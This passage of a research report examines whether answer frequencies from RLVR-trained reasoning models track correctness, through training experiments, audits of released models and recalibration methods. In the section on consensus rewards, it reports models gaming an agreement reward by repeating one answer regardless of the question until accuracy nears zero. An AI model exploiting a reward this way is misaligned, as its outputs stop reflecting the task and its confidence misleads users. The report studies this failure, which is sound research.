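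Most published comparisons also count how many questions a model can solve at least once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* reports that, with up to 8,192 attempts per question, the first version of ProRL lost 163 questions that its starting model could solve and gained 36. These losses bear on whether RLVR teaches new skills, but many of them matter little for estimating credence. If a right answer's frequency falls from 0.001 to 0, it was already too low to suggest that the answer might be true. The fall from 14 in 128 to 0 matters more, because a user could have noticed the alternative.

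### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised training

Released models differ from their starting models in many ways, including the data and the length of training, so Yang trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four received 100 GRPO updates on 8,000 problems, with different group sizes and KL penalties. The fifth received supervised training on written solutions to 1,405 of the same problems. Yang then drew 256 samples from each version for each of 1,000 test problems.

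| Version | Average share of the most common answer | Distinct answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51% | 18.2 |
| Supervised training | 69% | 8.6 |
| GRPO, four versions | 83% to 85% | 4.0 to 4.4 |

GRPO concentrated the answers much more than supervised training did, and it also improved accuracy more. On a larger set of 3,000 problems, single-sample accuracy rose by about 23 percentage points for one of the GRPO versions and 12 for the supervised version. Part of the difference in concentration may therefore reflect greater skill. The table doesn't include the accuracy of the top answers, so it can't show which version is better calibrated.

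Cutting the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.0001 barely changed how success rates responded to training. A possible explanation is that both weights are so small that the tilt formula predicts near-total concentration in either case. The actual share after 100 updates was about 84%, so training had not reached that optimum.

On the 3,000 problems, with 4,096 samples for each of the hardest, the four GRPO versions each solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at least once than the base model, while the supervised version solved 24 more. *The Invisible Leash* reports a similar contrast for a 7-billion-parameter model and its DAPO-trained and supervised versions. On Minerva, the DAPO version led with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%, but trailed with 256 attempts, 55.1% to 66.9%. These experiments make it fairly likely that reinforcement learning itself, and not just further training on mathematics,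 removes some minority answers, though both started from models in the Qwen2.5-Math family.

### Rewarding agreement instead of correctness

An answer key limits the damage concentration can do on training questions, because a wrong consensus gets no reward. Some researchers train without a key by sampling a group of outputs, treating the most common answer as correct, and rewarding the outputs that gave it. This method is a useful limiting case because it makes answer frequency the target of training.

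Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in this way on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first. Qwen2.5-7B's best checkpoint scored 71.0% on a standard mathematics test, up from 49.2% before training and not far below the 75.1% it reached when trained with a real answer key. Then accuracy fell sharply while the number of distinct answers shrank, until a model gave the same final answer to entire batches of different problems. With prolonged training, agreement was high and accuracy close to zero, so a top-answer frequency near 1 carried no information about correctness.

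Early training helped because agreement among sampled answers was initially decent evidence of correctness. Agreement stopped being evidence once the model could get the reward by repeating an answer regardless of the question. Ye and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to the answer tokens, whose probabilities moved much further from the original model's than those of the reasoning tokens. Preventing the reward from acting directly on the answer tokens prevented the collapse. Starting with a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, only delayed the decline.

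They also report a case in which training removed nearly all the variation between runs but hardly changed average accuracy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model directly on test questions, again without an answer key, and sampled 16 answers to each of 30 AIME problems. Average accuracy was 6.9% before training and 6.7% afterwards. Before training, the model solved seven of the problems at least once. Afterwards, it solved two of the 30 in all 16 attempts and the other 28 in none.

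Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, examined how a model settles on one answer to a question under this kind of reward. They used multiple-choice questions with single-token answers and no reasoning traces, so they could track the policy probability of every option exactly. They counted a question as decided once an option reached a probability of 0.95. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other option overtook that one in any of 1,792 decided questions.

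Which option wins depends partly on luck. When two options have similar probabilities, a few samples in the early steps can put either one ahead. Each time the leader wins the vote, the reward increases its lead. In a simulated question with two close leaders, the option that started slightly behind won 30% of the time. When the options' scores are independent, smaller training steps make the initial favourite more likely to win, but the winner still ends up with nearly all the probability. In a real network the options share parameters, so changes to the less likely options can also affect which of the two leaders wins.

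A model that began almost undecided can therefore end these experiments with an answer frequency above 0.95, and another training run with different random samples could have made it favor the other option just as strongly. A frequency produced this way is a poor record of what the model had learned about the question. RLVR with an answer key avoids this problem on questions where training finds and rewards the right answer, but on unseen questions there is no key to stop the model from concentrating on a wrong answer in a similar way.

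### Confidence measured from token probabilities

Other well-known evidence that RLVR makes models overconfident comes from token probabilities rather than answer counts. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with its long reasoning mode switched off. The model's average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

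They define this confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the output. Such a product could hardly be 0.88 for a worked solution of several hundred tokens, so the figure is presumably an average per token or covers only part of the output, and neither of these is an answer frequency.

The effect on calibration was mixed. The table shows their averages over five mathematics tests.

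| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Error in overconfident bins | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

ECE improved because the model made fewer mistakes, which is also why it improved for the answer-token probabilities that Yaldiz and colleagues measured. The error in overconfident bins got worse, and so did discrimination. As defined, the overconfidence measure is one part of ECE and cannot be larger than it, but the reported values are larger, so they probably average over the overconfident answers alone. If so, confidence exceeded accuracy by more among those answers after training.

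The confidence and ECE figures are also hard to reconcile. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The trained model answered 42.5% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly, so an average confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but the reported ECE is 0.37. The two results must come from different questions or different ways of computing confidence. The direction of the change is credible, but the exact numbers are less reliable.

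Jin and colleagues give stronger evidence about the cause because they directly varied how training rewarded entropy. They measured the average log-probability per token in right and wrong outputs. Before training, this average was higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's right outputs than for its wrong ones. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a small reward for low token entropy strengthened both effects. A small reward for high entropy weakened them, and doubling that reward weakened them further.

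This graded response suggests that the loss of token entropy contributes to the problem, at least for this measure and this model. Higher accuracy does not necessarily require that loss. In a further run, Jin and colleagues adjusted the entropy reward during training to keep token entropy near its original level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher than with ordinary GRPO. This result does not show that answer frequencies stayed informative, because ProRL and DAPO also kept token entropy up and their final answers still converged.

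## Audits of released models against correct answers and other confidence signals

Users of a released model can rarely compare it with the checkpoint that training started from, but with an answer key they can check how often answers with a given frequency are right. They can also check whether another signal, such as the model's stated confidence, separates right answers from wrong ones better. The published checks seem to contradict each other. In Ding's audit of GPT-4.1, almost half of the answers with a frequency of at least 0.8 were wrong on one test. In the mathematics results of Zollo and colleagues, frequency had an expected calibration error (ECE) of under four percentage points.

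### How often near-unanimous answers are wrong

In Ding's graduate-course data, participants sampled three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano) 50 times per question at temperature 1, on GPQA Diamond and AIME. Most prompts did not ask for reasoning, but one comparison was of mini with and without a request to reason first. The table gives the GPQA results. Each case is one participant's 50 samples on one question.

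| Model | Average top-answer frequency | Accuracy of top answer | ECE | Cases with frequency of 0.8 or more | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's average frequency exceeds its accuracy by 41 percentage points, which is also its ECE. The two numbers can match only if confidence exceeds accuracy in practically every bin, so the model is overconfident at lower frequencies too. Accepting only high-frequency answers doesn't help much. The table implies that GPT-4.1's top answer was right 52% of the time when its frequency was at least 0.8 and about 35% of the time otherwise. For mini with reasoning, the rates were 72% and 38%.

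The rank correlation between the top answer's frequency and its correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. For each model, it was higher on AIME than on GPQA. The lowest correlation was for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. On the same questions, Mini had a correlation of 0.35 and was slightly more accurate, although it repeated its answers less. Ding mentions that post-training can make a model repeat its answers more, but does not identify the cause in this case.

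Participants in the course wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding reran 48 of the GPQA questions with known versions from April 2025 and 20 samples each. Both models got 48% right, and GPT-4.1 again had the higher average frequency, 0.89 compared with 0.82 for mini. The differences in ECE and rank correlation went in the same direction as before but were too small to be statistically clear with 48 questions.

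A more serious limit for this question is that OpenAI did not train any of these models to reason at length, and the 48% figure comes from prompts that did not ask for a trace. When mini reasoned before answering, its single-sample accuracy on GPQA rose by 6.7 percentage points and its near-unanimous answers were wrong less often. The rank correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.38, though the evidence for that increase was borderline.

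Reasoning models do much better on competition mathematics. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent problems. They took the majority answer from 16 samples of a model, then drew eight more samples from the same model. The majority answer was correct 78.4% of the time. Their figures imply that at least seven of the eight new samples matched the majority answer in about 72% of the cases where it was correct and 14% of the cases where it was wrong. When at least seven matched, the majority answer was wrong about 5% of the time.

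When a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, its answer frequencies can match its accuracy on average but be useless for finding its mistakes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results from five samples per question on the American law school admission test. On 77 official questions, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the same answer in all five samples 95% to 97% of the time, and their majority answers were right 96% to 97% of the time. On the few questions a model missed, it gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, so a user could not have found those errors by looking for disagreement among the samples.

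The paper concludes that such errors are deterministic, but the results on its larger set of 1,037 questions suggest that many are not. On that set, voting corrected 13 of about 30 errors in Claude Opus 4's first samples and 14 of about 25 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It also introduced four errors for Claude and three for Gemini.

Even a weak signal can reduce sampling costs. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus, which used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50 with no increase in errors. Sending questions with low answer frequency to a larger model, GPT-4.1, worked less well. This policy got at most 36% of GPQA questions right, compared with 40% when mini answered everything, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on the questions it received.

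### What the samples agree about

Part of the agreement on GPQA reflects the options' positions in the list rather than their content. Ding sampled answers to 48 questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, 50 times each. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content across the orders on 56% of the questions, and mini's on only 35%. Both models also chose the last option, D, on about 15% of questions, compared with 25% for an even spread.

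A frequency near 1 can therefore depend on an arbitrary formatting choice. If a model gives one answer in all 50 samples with one order and a different answer in all 50 with another, neither frequency is a sensible credence.

Mini's accuracy also fell in the shuffled orders, from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. A preference for certain letters alone would not explain these drops, because Ding had chosen equal numbers of questions with each correct letter. The confidence intervals overlap for mini, so chance may have contributed.

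Many of the errors did not depend on one participant's prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got a near-unanimous wrong answer, and on half of the questions at least one participant did. An average of only 2.5 participants ran each question on each model, so the 28% figure would probably be lower with more prompts.

Ding then put the same questions to three Claude models, with ten samples each. These models reason internally even when prompted for a direct answer, so they are closer to the reasoning models this report covers. Near-unanimous answers were wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus's answers were the most consistent, with an average frequency of 0.94, but it got 58% right, compared with Sonnet's 63%. That difference is about two of the 48 questions, so it is weak evidence that the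 largest model in a family is generally the worst calibrated.

The errors also overlapped between companies. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet missed 14 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their general preferences for each letter would have produced about five matches. GPT-4.1 and Haiku matched on 10 of 15 shared errors, also about twice the expected number. GPT-4.1 and Opus matched on 6 of 12, which chance could more easily explain. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so agreement from a second model adds less support than agreement from an independent source would.

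Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. All four models missed six of the 46 questions they had in common, and on one they all chose D when the key listed B. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions seem ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A model that consistently answers such a question correctly will look overconfident.

### Frequency and stated confidence in reasoning models

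A model can state its confidence after a single run, so measuring answer frequency is worthwhile only if it adds enough to justify the extra samples. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared the two signals in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used 17 tasks and allowed up to 60,000 tokens per output. They generated ten samples per question, repeatedly drew smaller sets from them, and computed three scores for each set: the frequency of the top answer, the average stated confidence of the samples that gave that answer, and the mean of those two numbers.

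They measured AUROC because stated confidence often has the wrong scale and a frequency from a few samples can take only a few values. The scores below therefore measure discrimination, not calibration.

| Domain | Samples | Top-answer frequency | Stated confidence | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | 2 | 0.706 | 0.734 | 0.842 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.884 |
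| Science, health and economics (8 tasks) | 2 | 0.666 | 0.758 | 0.802 |
| Science, health and economics | 8 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business (6 tasks) | 2 | 0.633 | 0.704 | 0.749 |
| Humanities, law and business | 8 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.770 |

Stated confidence did better in every domain, although its lead shrank as the number of samples grew. Part of frequency's weakness at two samples is arithmetic. Two samples either agree or disagree, so the top-answer frequency is 1 or 0.5, and most pairs of questions tie. Counting each tie as half a win gives

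AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

where a is the share of right answers on which the two samples agree and b is the same share for wrong answers. The AUROC of 0.706 in mathematics means that agreement was 41 percentage points more common among right answers. That is a substantial difference, but a score with two possible values can't rank the many questions on which both samples agree.

AIME was the main exception to stated confidence's lead. At eight samples, frequency had an AUROC of 0.900 there and stated confidence 0.817, but this result depends on very few errors. Because gpt-oss-20b got about 98% of the 60 problems right, its AUROC depends on where a single missed problem falls in the ranking. For the distilled DeepSeek model, which made the most errors, stated confidence led by 0.952 to 0.897. Qwen3 provides the best support for the exception, with frequency ahead by 0.880 to 0.706, but it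 made only about eight errors.

AIME also raises frequency's average for mathematics considerably. On the other two mathematics tasks, which have over 1,300 questions each, frequency averaged 0.742 and stated confidence 0.812. Outside mathematics, frequency scored higher than stated confidence in law (0.668 to 0.594) and, by less than 0.01, in physics and engineering.

Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b at its low and high reasoning settings. For the same number of generated tokens, frequency separated correct from incorrect answers much less well with extended reasoning than with shallow reasoning in mathematics, physics and psychology, while stated confidence still separated them well. A fixed number of tokens allows more samples when traces are short, which favours frequency at the low setting. Longer reasoning may also remove the errors that were easiest to detect, leaving those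 that the model makes consistently.

Zollo and colleagues found a much larger advantage for frequency in nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows averages over all 36 pairs of model and dataset, with 1,000 questions per dataset. Frequency is the share of 100 further samples that gave the same answer as the first sample.

| Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
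| Frequency in 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Average token probability of the whole output | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |

These frequencies separated correct from incorrect answers better than even a single-sample score (AUROC 0.732) that the same researchers had fitted to correct answers. The researchers also use answer agreement to train a predictor that needs only one sample when used.

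The number of samples explains part of the disagreement with Del and colleagues, since Zollo and colleagues compared 100 samples with one statement of confidence. The way each group obtained that statement also differed. Zollo and colleagues had the model judge a finished answer in a separate response and give its reasons in at most four sentences, while Del and colleagues asked for a number alongside the answer, at the end of a long trace. Poor wording is a less likely explanation, because Zollo and colleagues had picked the best of ten prompts.

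Frequency worked better on some datasets than others. Among the five Qwen3 models, its average AUROC was 0.903 on a multilingual mathematics test and 0.894 on trivia, but 0.718 on WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions. Calibration was also worst on WebQuestions. The grader for that dataset used substring matching, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong and made consistent answers look overconfident. Larger models did not have better calibrated frequencies, and the smallest Qwen3 model had the lowest calibration error of the five.

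Ding compared confidence signals for mini on 50 GPQA questions, too few to establish which signal best tracks correctness. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for frequency, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability that mini gave to "True" when asked about its own answer, all with wide intervals. A combination of the signals' ranks had an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for frequency. That improvement may be a coincidence, because ranks average about one half and mini was right about half the time.

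### Signals from tokens and from semantic entropy

The weak result for answer-token probability in the 36 pairs fits the saturation that Yaldiz and colleagues found after reasoning, but the effect varies between models. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked vision-language models whether an object was present in an image and used the entropy of the answer tokens to find false "yes" answers. The entropy's AUROC was 0.899 for the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly and 0.492 for the version that reasons first. It was 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B, a reasoning model from another family. These figures rest on 34 to 51 false answers per model. Singal also took the most likely token at every step, so the experiment did not directly test sampled frequencies.

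*Know What You Know* (2026) tested two distilled DeepSeek models on 1,000 problems, with eight outputs per problem. Entropy in the final answer predicted errors a little better than entropy in the reasoning trace, with AUROCs of 0.778 versus 0.745 for the smaller model and 0.738 versus 0.700 for the larger. The paper probably measured entropy over the tokens of the final reply rather than over answers grouped across samples, in which case it did not test semantic entropy.

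Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, measured semantic entropy in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled ten answers without reasoning to each of 270 questions, and the entropy of those answers predicted whether the most common one was right with an AUROC of 0.88. Only 37% of these most common answers were right, compared with 55% of the answers given after about 200 tokens of reasoning. The result shows that disagreement among quick answers can reveal what a reasoning model doesn't know, but not that the disagreement persists when every run reasons for thousands of tokens.

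### Do frequency and stated confidence measure one thing?

In experiments by Del and colleagues, the mean of the two signals did better than either alone in all three domains. Two samples combined with stated confidence did better than eight samples of either signal alone. This result is relevant to whether both signals reflect a single underlying credence.

The gain from combining the two signals means that at least one of them does not rank the questions in order of the model's credence. If both tracked the same credence, each rising whenever it rose, they and their mean would all put the questions in the same order, and combining them would gain nothing.

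Noise seems to explain some of the gain from averaging, particularly in mathematics, but probably not all of it. A frequency from a few samples is a rough estimate of the policy probability, and averaging two noisy measures of the same quantity usually gives a better one. If noise were the whole explanation, the gain should shrink steadily as samples accumulate. Between two and eight samples, the advantage of the mean over stated confidence fell from 0.108 to 0.070 in mathematics and from 0.044 to 0.037 in the sciences, but barely changed in the humanities, from 0.045 to 0.044. Eight samples still leave a good deal of noise, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain would remain with hundreds.

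The rank correlation between answer frequency and stated confidence rose with the number of samples, as expected if both partly reflect the same uncertainty. It was lowest in mathematics, where combining the two helped most. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals had some weight. This makes sense with two samples, because stated confidence can rank the many questions that tie on frequency.

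Podolak and Verma propose that a model has no direct access to its uncertainty and has to explore possible answers before it can report a useful confidence. On their account, a long trace does this within one run and repeated sampling does it across runs. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 when they allowed no reasoning and about 0.80 with 500 tokens of it. With 3,500 tokens, stated confidence roughly matched semantic entropy on mathematics. On factual questions, 200 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed, so reasoning helped the model judge its answers even when it didn't improve them. A separate model that read only the trace could largely reproduce the stated confidence.

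If this account is right, counting final answers discards information that stated confidence keeps. If every trace reaches the same answer by a narrow margin and states 60% confidence, the answer's frequency is 1, and the uncertainty shows only in the text and the stated number. This would explain the gain from combining the signals, though Del and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The evidence does not show that models have no direct access to their uncertainty, because a model may report its confidence poorly even when it has the relevant information. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance, while a simple classifier trained on its activations reached as much as 0.837. Gemma 3 4B is a different and much smaller model, but its activations evidently carried information about correctness that was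 missing from its stated confidence.

### When the correct answer never appears

Reading frequencies as credences means giving a credence of 0 to any answer missing from the sample, even if it is correct. In Ma and Zhang's experiments, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in 87.7% of all cases, but in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong (95% confidence interval: 32% to 56%).

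Some of the answers may be missing by chance, since 16 samples will miss an answer that the policy gives with 17% probability about 5% of the time. Others may be so rare that no practical number of samples would find them.

Answer frequencies can show that the top answer is doubtful even when the correct answer is missing from the samples. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new samples repeated the same wrong answer in 31% of cases. In another 60%, the new answers were too scattered for any answer to reach five. Most of the remaining cases had too few readable answers or at least five votes for a different answer. A program could use low agreement to refer a question to a human, even if it could not find the correct answer in the samples.

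The models could sometimes reach a correct answer by writing programs, which the researchers then ran. On some problems, at least six of eight programs gave the same answer, and it differed from the original vote. Replacing the vote with that answer corrected about 12% of the wrong votes and made none of the right ones wrong. The answer frequencies from ordinary reasoning had understated what the models could work out, although these corrections came from a small number of questions.

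Errors are harder to catch when every sample gives the same wrong answer. Althoubi describes a 2025 experiment with fifteen samples per question that separated these unanimous errors from wrong answers that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for the varying errors and 0.46 for the unanimous ones. The second result follows almost from the definition, because unanimous answers have an entropy of 0. The experiment also found that unanimous errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

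### Comparing the audits on one scale

Ding's rank correlations look much worse than the AUROCs of Del and colleagues, but the two measures have different ranges. A rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1 when all the frequencies differ. If p is the share of top answers that are right, and few frequencies are tied, the two measures are related by

rank correlation ≈ √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

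For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, p is 0.48 and the correlation is 0.20, which gives an AUROC of about 0.62. Ties make the true value slightly lower. The table shows Ding's other results, converted the same way, beside those of Del and colleagues, who used eight samples.

| Test | Model | AUROC of top-answer frequency |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 (Ding) | about 0.62 |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first (Ding) | about 0.72 |
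| GPQA | Three reasoning models (Del and colleagues) | 0.75 |
| AIME | GPT-4.1 (Ding) | about 0.74 |
| AIME | GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first (Ding) | about 0.84 |
| AIME | Three reasoning models (Del and colleagues) | 0.90 |

On this scale the audits are fairly consistent. Frequency ranks answers better on AIME than on GPQA, and better in models that reason first than in GPT-4.1 without a request to reason. The number of possible answers probably explains the difference between the tests. Wrong answers to an AIME problem can be spread over a thousand integers, which lowers the top answer's frequency and makes the error easier to detect, but a GPQA question has only three wrong options. GPT-4.1's average frequency was 0.46 on AIME and 0.89 on GPQA, although it also got far fewer AIME problems right.

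When nearly every answer frequency is near 1, expected calibration error (ECE) stays close to the error rate, so it depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Most of the models that Zollo and colleagues tested got around 90% or more of GSM8K problems right, so a low ECE there is weaker evidence for reading frequencies as credences than the same ECE would be on the harder GPQA.

AUROC also depends on which answer is scored. Ding and Del and colleagues scored the most common answer, while Zollo and colleagues scored one sampled answer, which was sometimes a minority answer. Suppose that on every question the right answer has a frequency of 0.7 and a wrong one has 0.3. The most common answer is always right, so there are no errors to detect. A single sampled answer is wrong 30% of the time, but wrong answers always have a lower frequency than right ones, so the AUROC is 1. Scoring single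 answers therefore adds easy cases in which the sampled answer differs from the model's most common one. This could explain part of the gap between the AUROC of 0.836 in the 36 pairs and the lower figures that Del and colleagues report for most tasks.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an even higher AUROC, 0.999, for ten samples from Gemma 3 4B. This figure should not count as evidence, because the confidence score seems to have been the number of correct samples, which nobody can compute without the answer key.

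The audits also differ, to a lesser extent, in how they treat unreadable outputs. Del and colleagues discarded them, Ma and Zhang counted them as abstentions, and Zollo and colleagues marked them wrong. A threshold chosen from one audit can therefore accept quite different answers if a user treats unreadable outputs differently.

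## Attempts to recover or preserve credences by recalibration and training

If answers with a frequency of 0.9 are right 60% of the time, the frequency is miscalibrated, but it may still help show which answers are more likely to be right. Someone with an answer key can correct the miscalibration. No correction can add information that the samples lack, so attempts at correction also show how much of a model's uncertainty remains after training, and where.

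### Correcting the scale with labelled questions

Suppose a developer samples twenty traces for each of 1,000 questions with known answers, and gets the invented results below.

| Top-answer frequency | Questions | Average frequency | Top answers right | Accuracy | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or less | 100 | 0.36 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 100 | 0.58 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
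| 0.70 to 0.80 | 100 | 0.75 | 42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.91 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 500 | 1.00 | 410 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The average frequency is 0.85 and the accuracy is 65%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. The last column comes from isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as frequency rises. Accuracy falls from the second row to the third, so the method merges them and assigns both 87/200, or about 0.44. Logistic regression, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. It needs fewer labelled questions but fits badly if the true relationship has another shape.

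On new questions from the same source, the corrected confidences should be about right, with a standard error of about five percentage points for a row of 100 questions and under two for the row of 500. The correction does not improve discrimination, because it keeps the questions in the same order apart from the new ties.

The corrected value is also only an average over a class of questions. Suppose the 500 unanimous answers include 300 to school mathematics problems, of which 288 are right, and 200 to hard science questions, of which 122 are right. The map assigns 0.82 to all of them, although accuracy is 96% on the mathematics problems and 61% on the science questions. If the developer then uses the map on science questions alone, it will overstate the accuracy of unanimous answers by 21 points. The audits of released models found a larger gap in accuracy between GPT-4.1's near-unanimous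 answers on GPQA and those of reasoning models on competition mathematics.

More flexible corrections also have difficulty with new subjects. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a second, 7-billion-parameter language model to read an RLVR model's finished output and estimate the probability that its answer was right. On held-out questions like those in its training data, from a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed, this classifier had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On six other datasets, its ECE was 0.24 and its AUROC 0.58. For a classifier trained on mathematics, ECE similarly rose from 0.10 to 0.33 and AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55, so both its calibration and its ranking of answers got worse.

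### What twenty identical answers leave out

Half of the questions in the example have a frequency of 1, so any map from frequency to confidence gives them all the same confidence, even though the model's credences could be quite different. Under the tilt formula for correctness rewards, with a penalty weight of λ = 0.05 and a base frequency equal to the credence, a model with a credence of 0.7 in one of two answers gives the other answer about once in 7,000 runs. At a credence of 0.9, it does so about once in 80 million runs.

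If the model's credence were 0.7, twenty samples would all agree 99.7% of the time, and if it were 0.9, they would practically always agree. Unanimous agreement therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 over 0.7 by only 1.003. A user would need about 21,000 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing even one different answer at a credence of 0.7. At the average length of Mallappa's traces on competition mathematics, that would be about 78 million tokens for one question.

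The policy probabilities still differ, so the network retains information that the count loses. When the answer is a single token with no trace before it, a user can read its probability directly and reverse most of the distortion. Dividing the log-odds by 11 turns the trained probabilities for credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.60, 0.69 and 0.84. This is a temperature adjustment, which may help explain why a single temperature corrected the letter probabilities of RLHF models fairly well in tests by Kadavath and colleagues. After a long trace, the answer token's probability mostly reflects that trace's conclusion, so sampling is the only practical way to estimate the policy probability.

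### Bringing back variation between samples

Users can apply a temperature only to each token, not to a reasoning model's distribution of final answers, and a token temperature of 11 would produce gibberish. Smaller changes help when answers are short. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature per model on labelled questions, usually by minimising the log loss on the reference answers. They then sampled responses at that temperature and grouped them by meaning. For three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fitted temperature improved calibration and discrimination compared with fixed temperatures such as 0.5. The improvement held for plain answer frequencies and for six other ways of scoring the groups.

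A single temperature also beat a more flexible method that learns a separate temperature for each token position, which tended to overfit to filler words. However, this way of fitting requires reference text, and an answer key contains no reasoning traces. The developer of a reasoning model would therefore have to sample at several temperatures and compare the resulting answer frequencies with accuracy.

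The extra spread in long traces probably would not reflect the model's uncertainty. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of a slip from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 at each of 1,000 steps. The share of traces with at least one slip then rises from 10% to 63%. The added disagreement depends on the number of steps, and a model can be quite sure of an answer that takes many steps to reach. The amount of extra spread also varies between models. The answer frequencies of Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model changed a great deal with temperature, but Zollo and colleagues found that sampling reasoning models at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 did not significantly change the confidence estimates they derived from agreement.

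Shuffling the options gives results that are easier to interpret. If a model always picks the last option regardless of its content, counting answers by content over many random orders gives each of four options a frequency of 0.25, which is a reasonable credence for a model that knows nothing about the question. Ding's shuffling test suggests that this would expose a lot of disagreement among GPT-4.1's answers that a fixed order hides. Rewording the question can also reveal that an answer depends on irrelevant details. But a model that has a stable credence of 0.7 in one answer and always gives its best guess would give that answer for every wording and order, so neither method would recover the 0.7.

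Sampling from the base model or an earlier checkpoint also restores variation, but it measures the uncertainty of a different set of weights. In Yang's experiments, training greatly raised the success rate on some problems, so the earlier frequency can badly understate what the trained model can do. The earlier samples are probably more useful as a warning. If they often contain an answer that the trained model never gives, a user has a reason to check it.

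Another option is to ask for several answers within one trace. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, tried this with versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to give one answer. They used DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset with several correct diagnoses per case, and the HotpotQA questions with missing evidence. For the RLVR model, asking for a list produced more correct answers per question than drawing the same number of separate samples (0.67 compared with 0.62 on diagnosis, and 0.23 compared with 0.17 on HotpotQA). The model evidently still had some access to alternatives that it seldom gave as its final answer. But a model also trained to state its confidence produced fewer correct diagnoses in a list than in separate samples (0.49 compared with 0.65).

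### Entropy bonuses

Developers can also try to preserve the variation by adding a reward for entropy during RLVR. If the bonus acted directly on the distribution over two answers, with half the weight of the correctness reward, the optimal frequencies for credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 would be 0.60, 0.69 and 0.83. These frequencies are close to calibrated, but the match is much worse with more answers. For credences of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the same bonus would give the third answer a frequency of 0.18.

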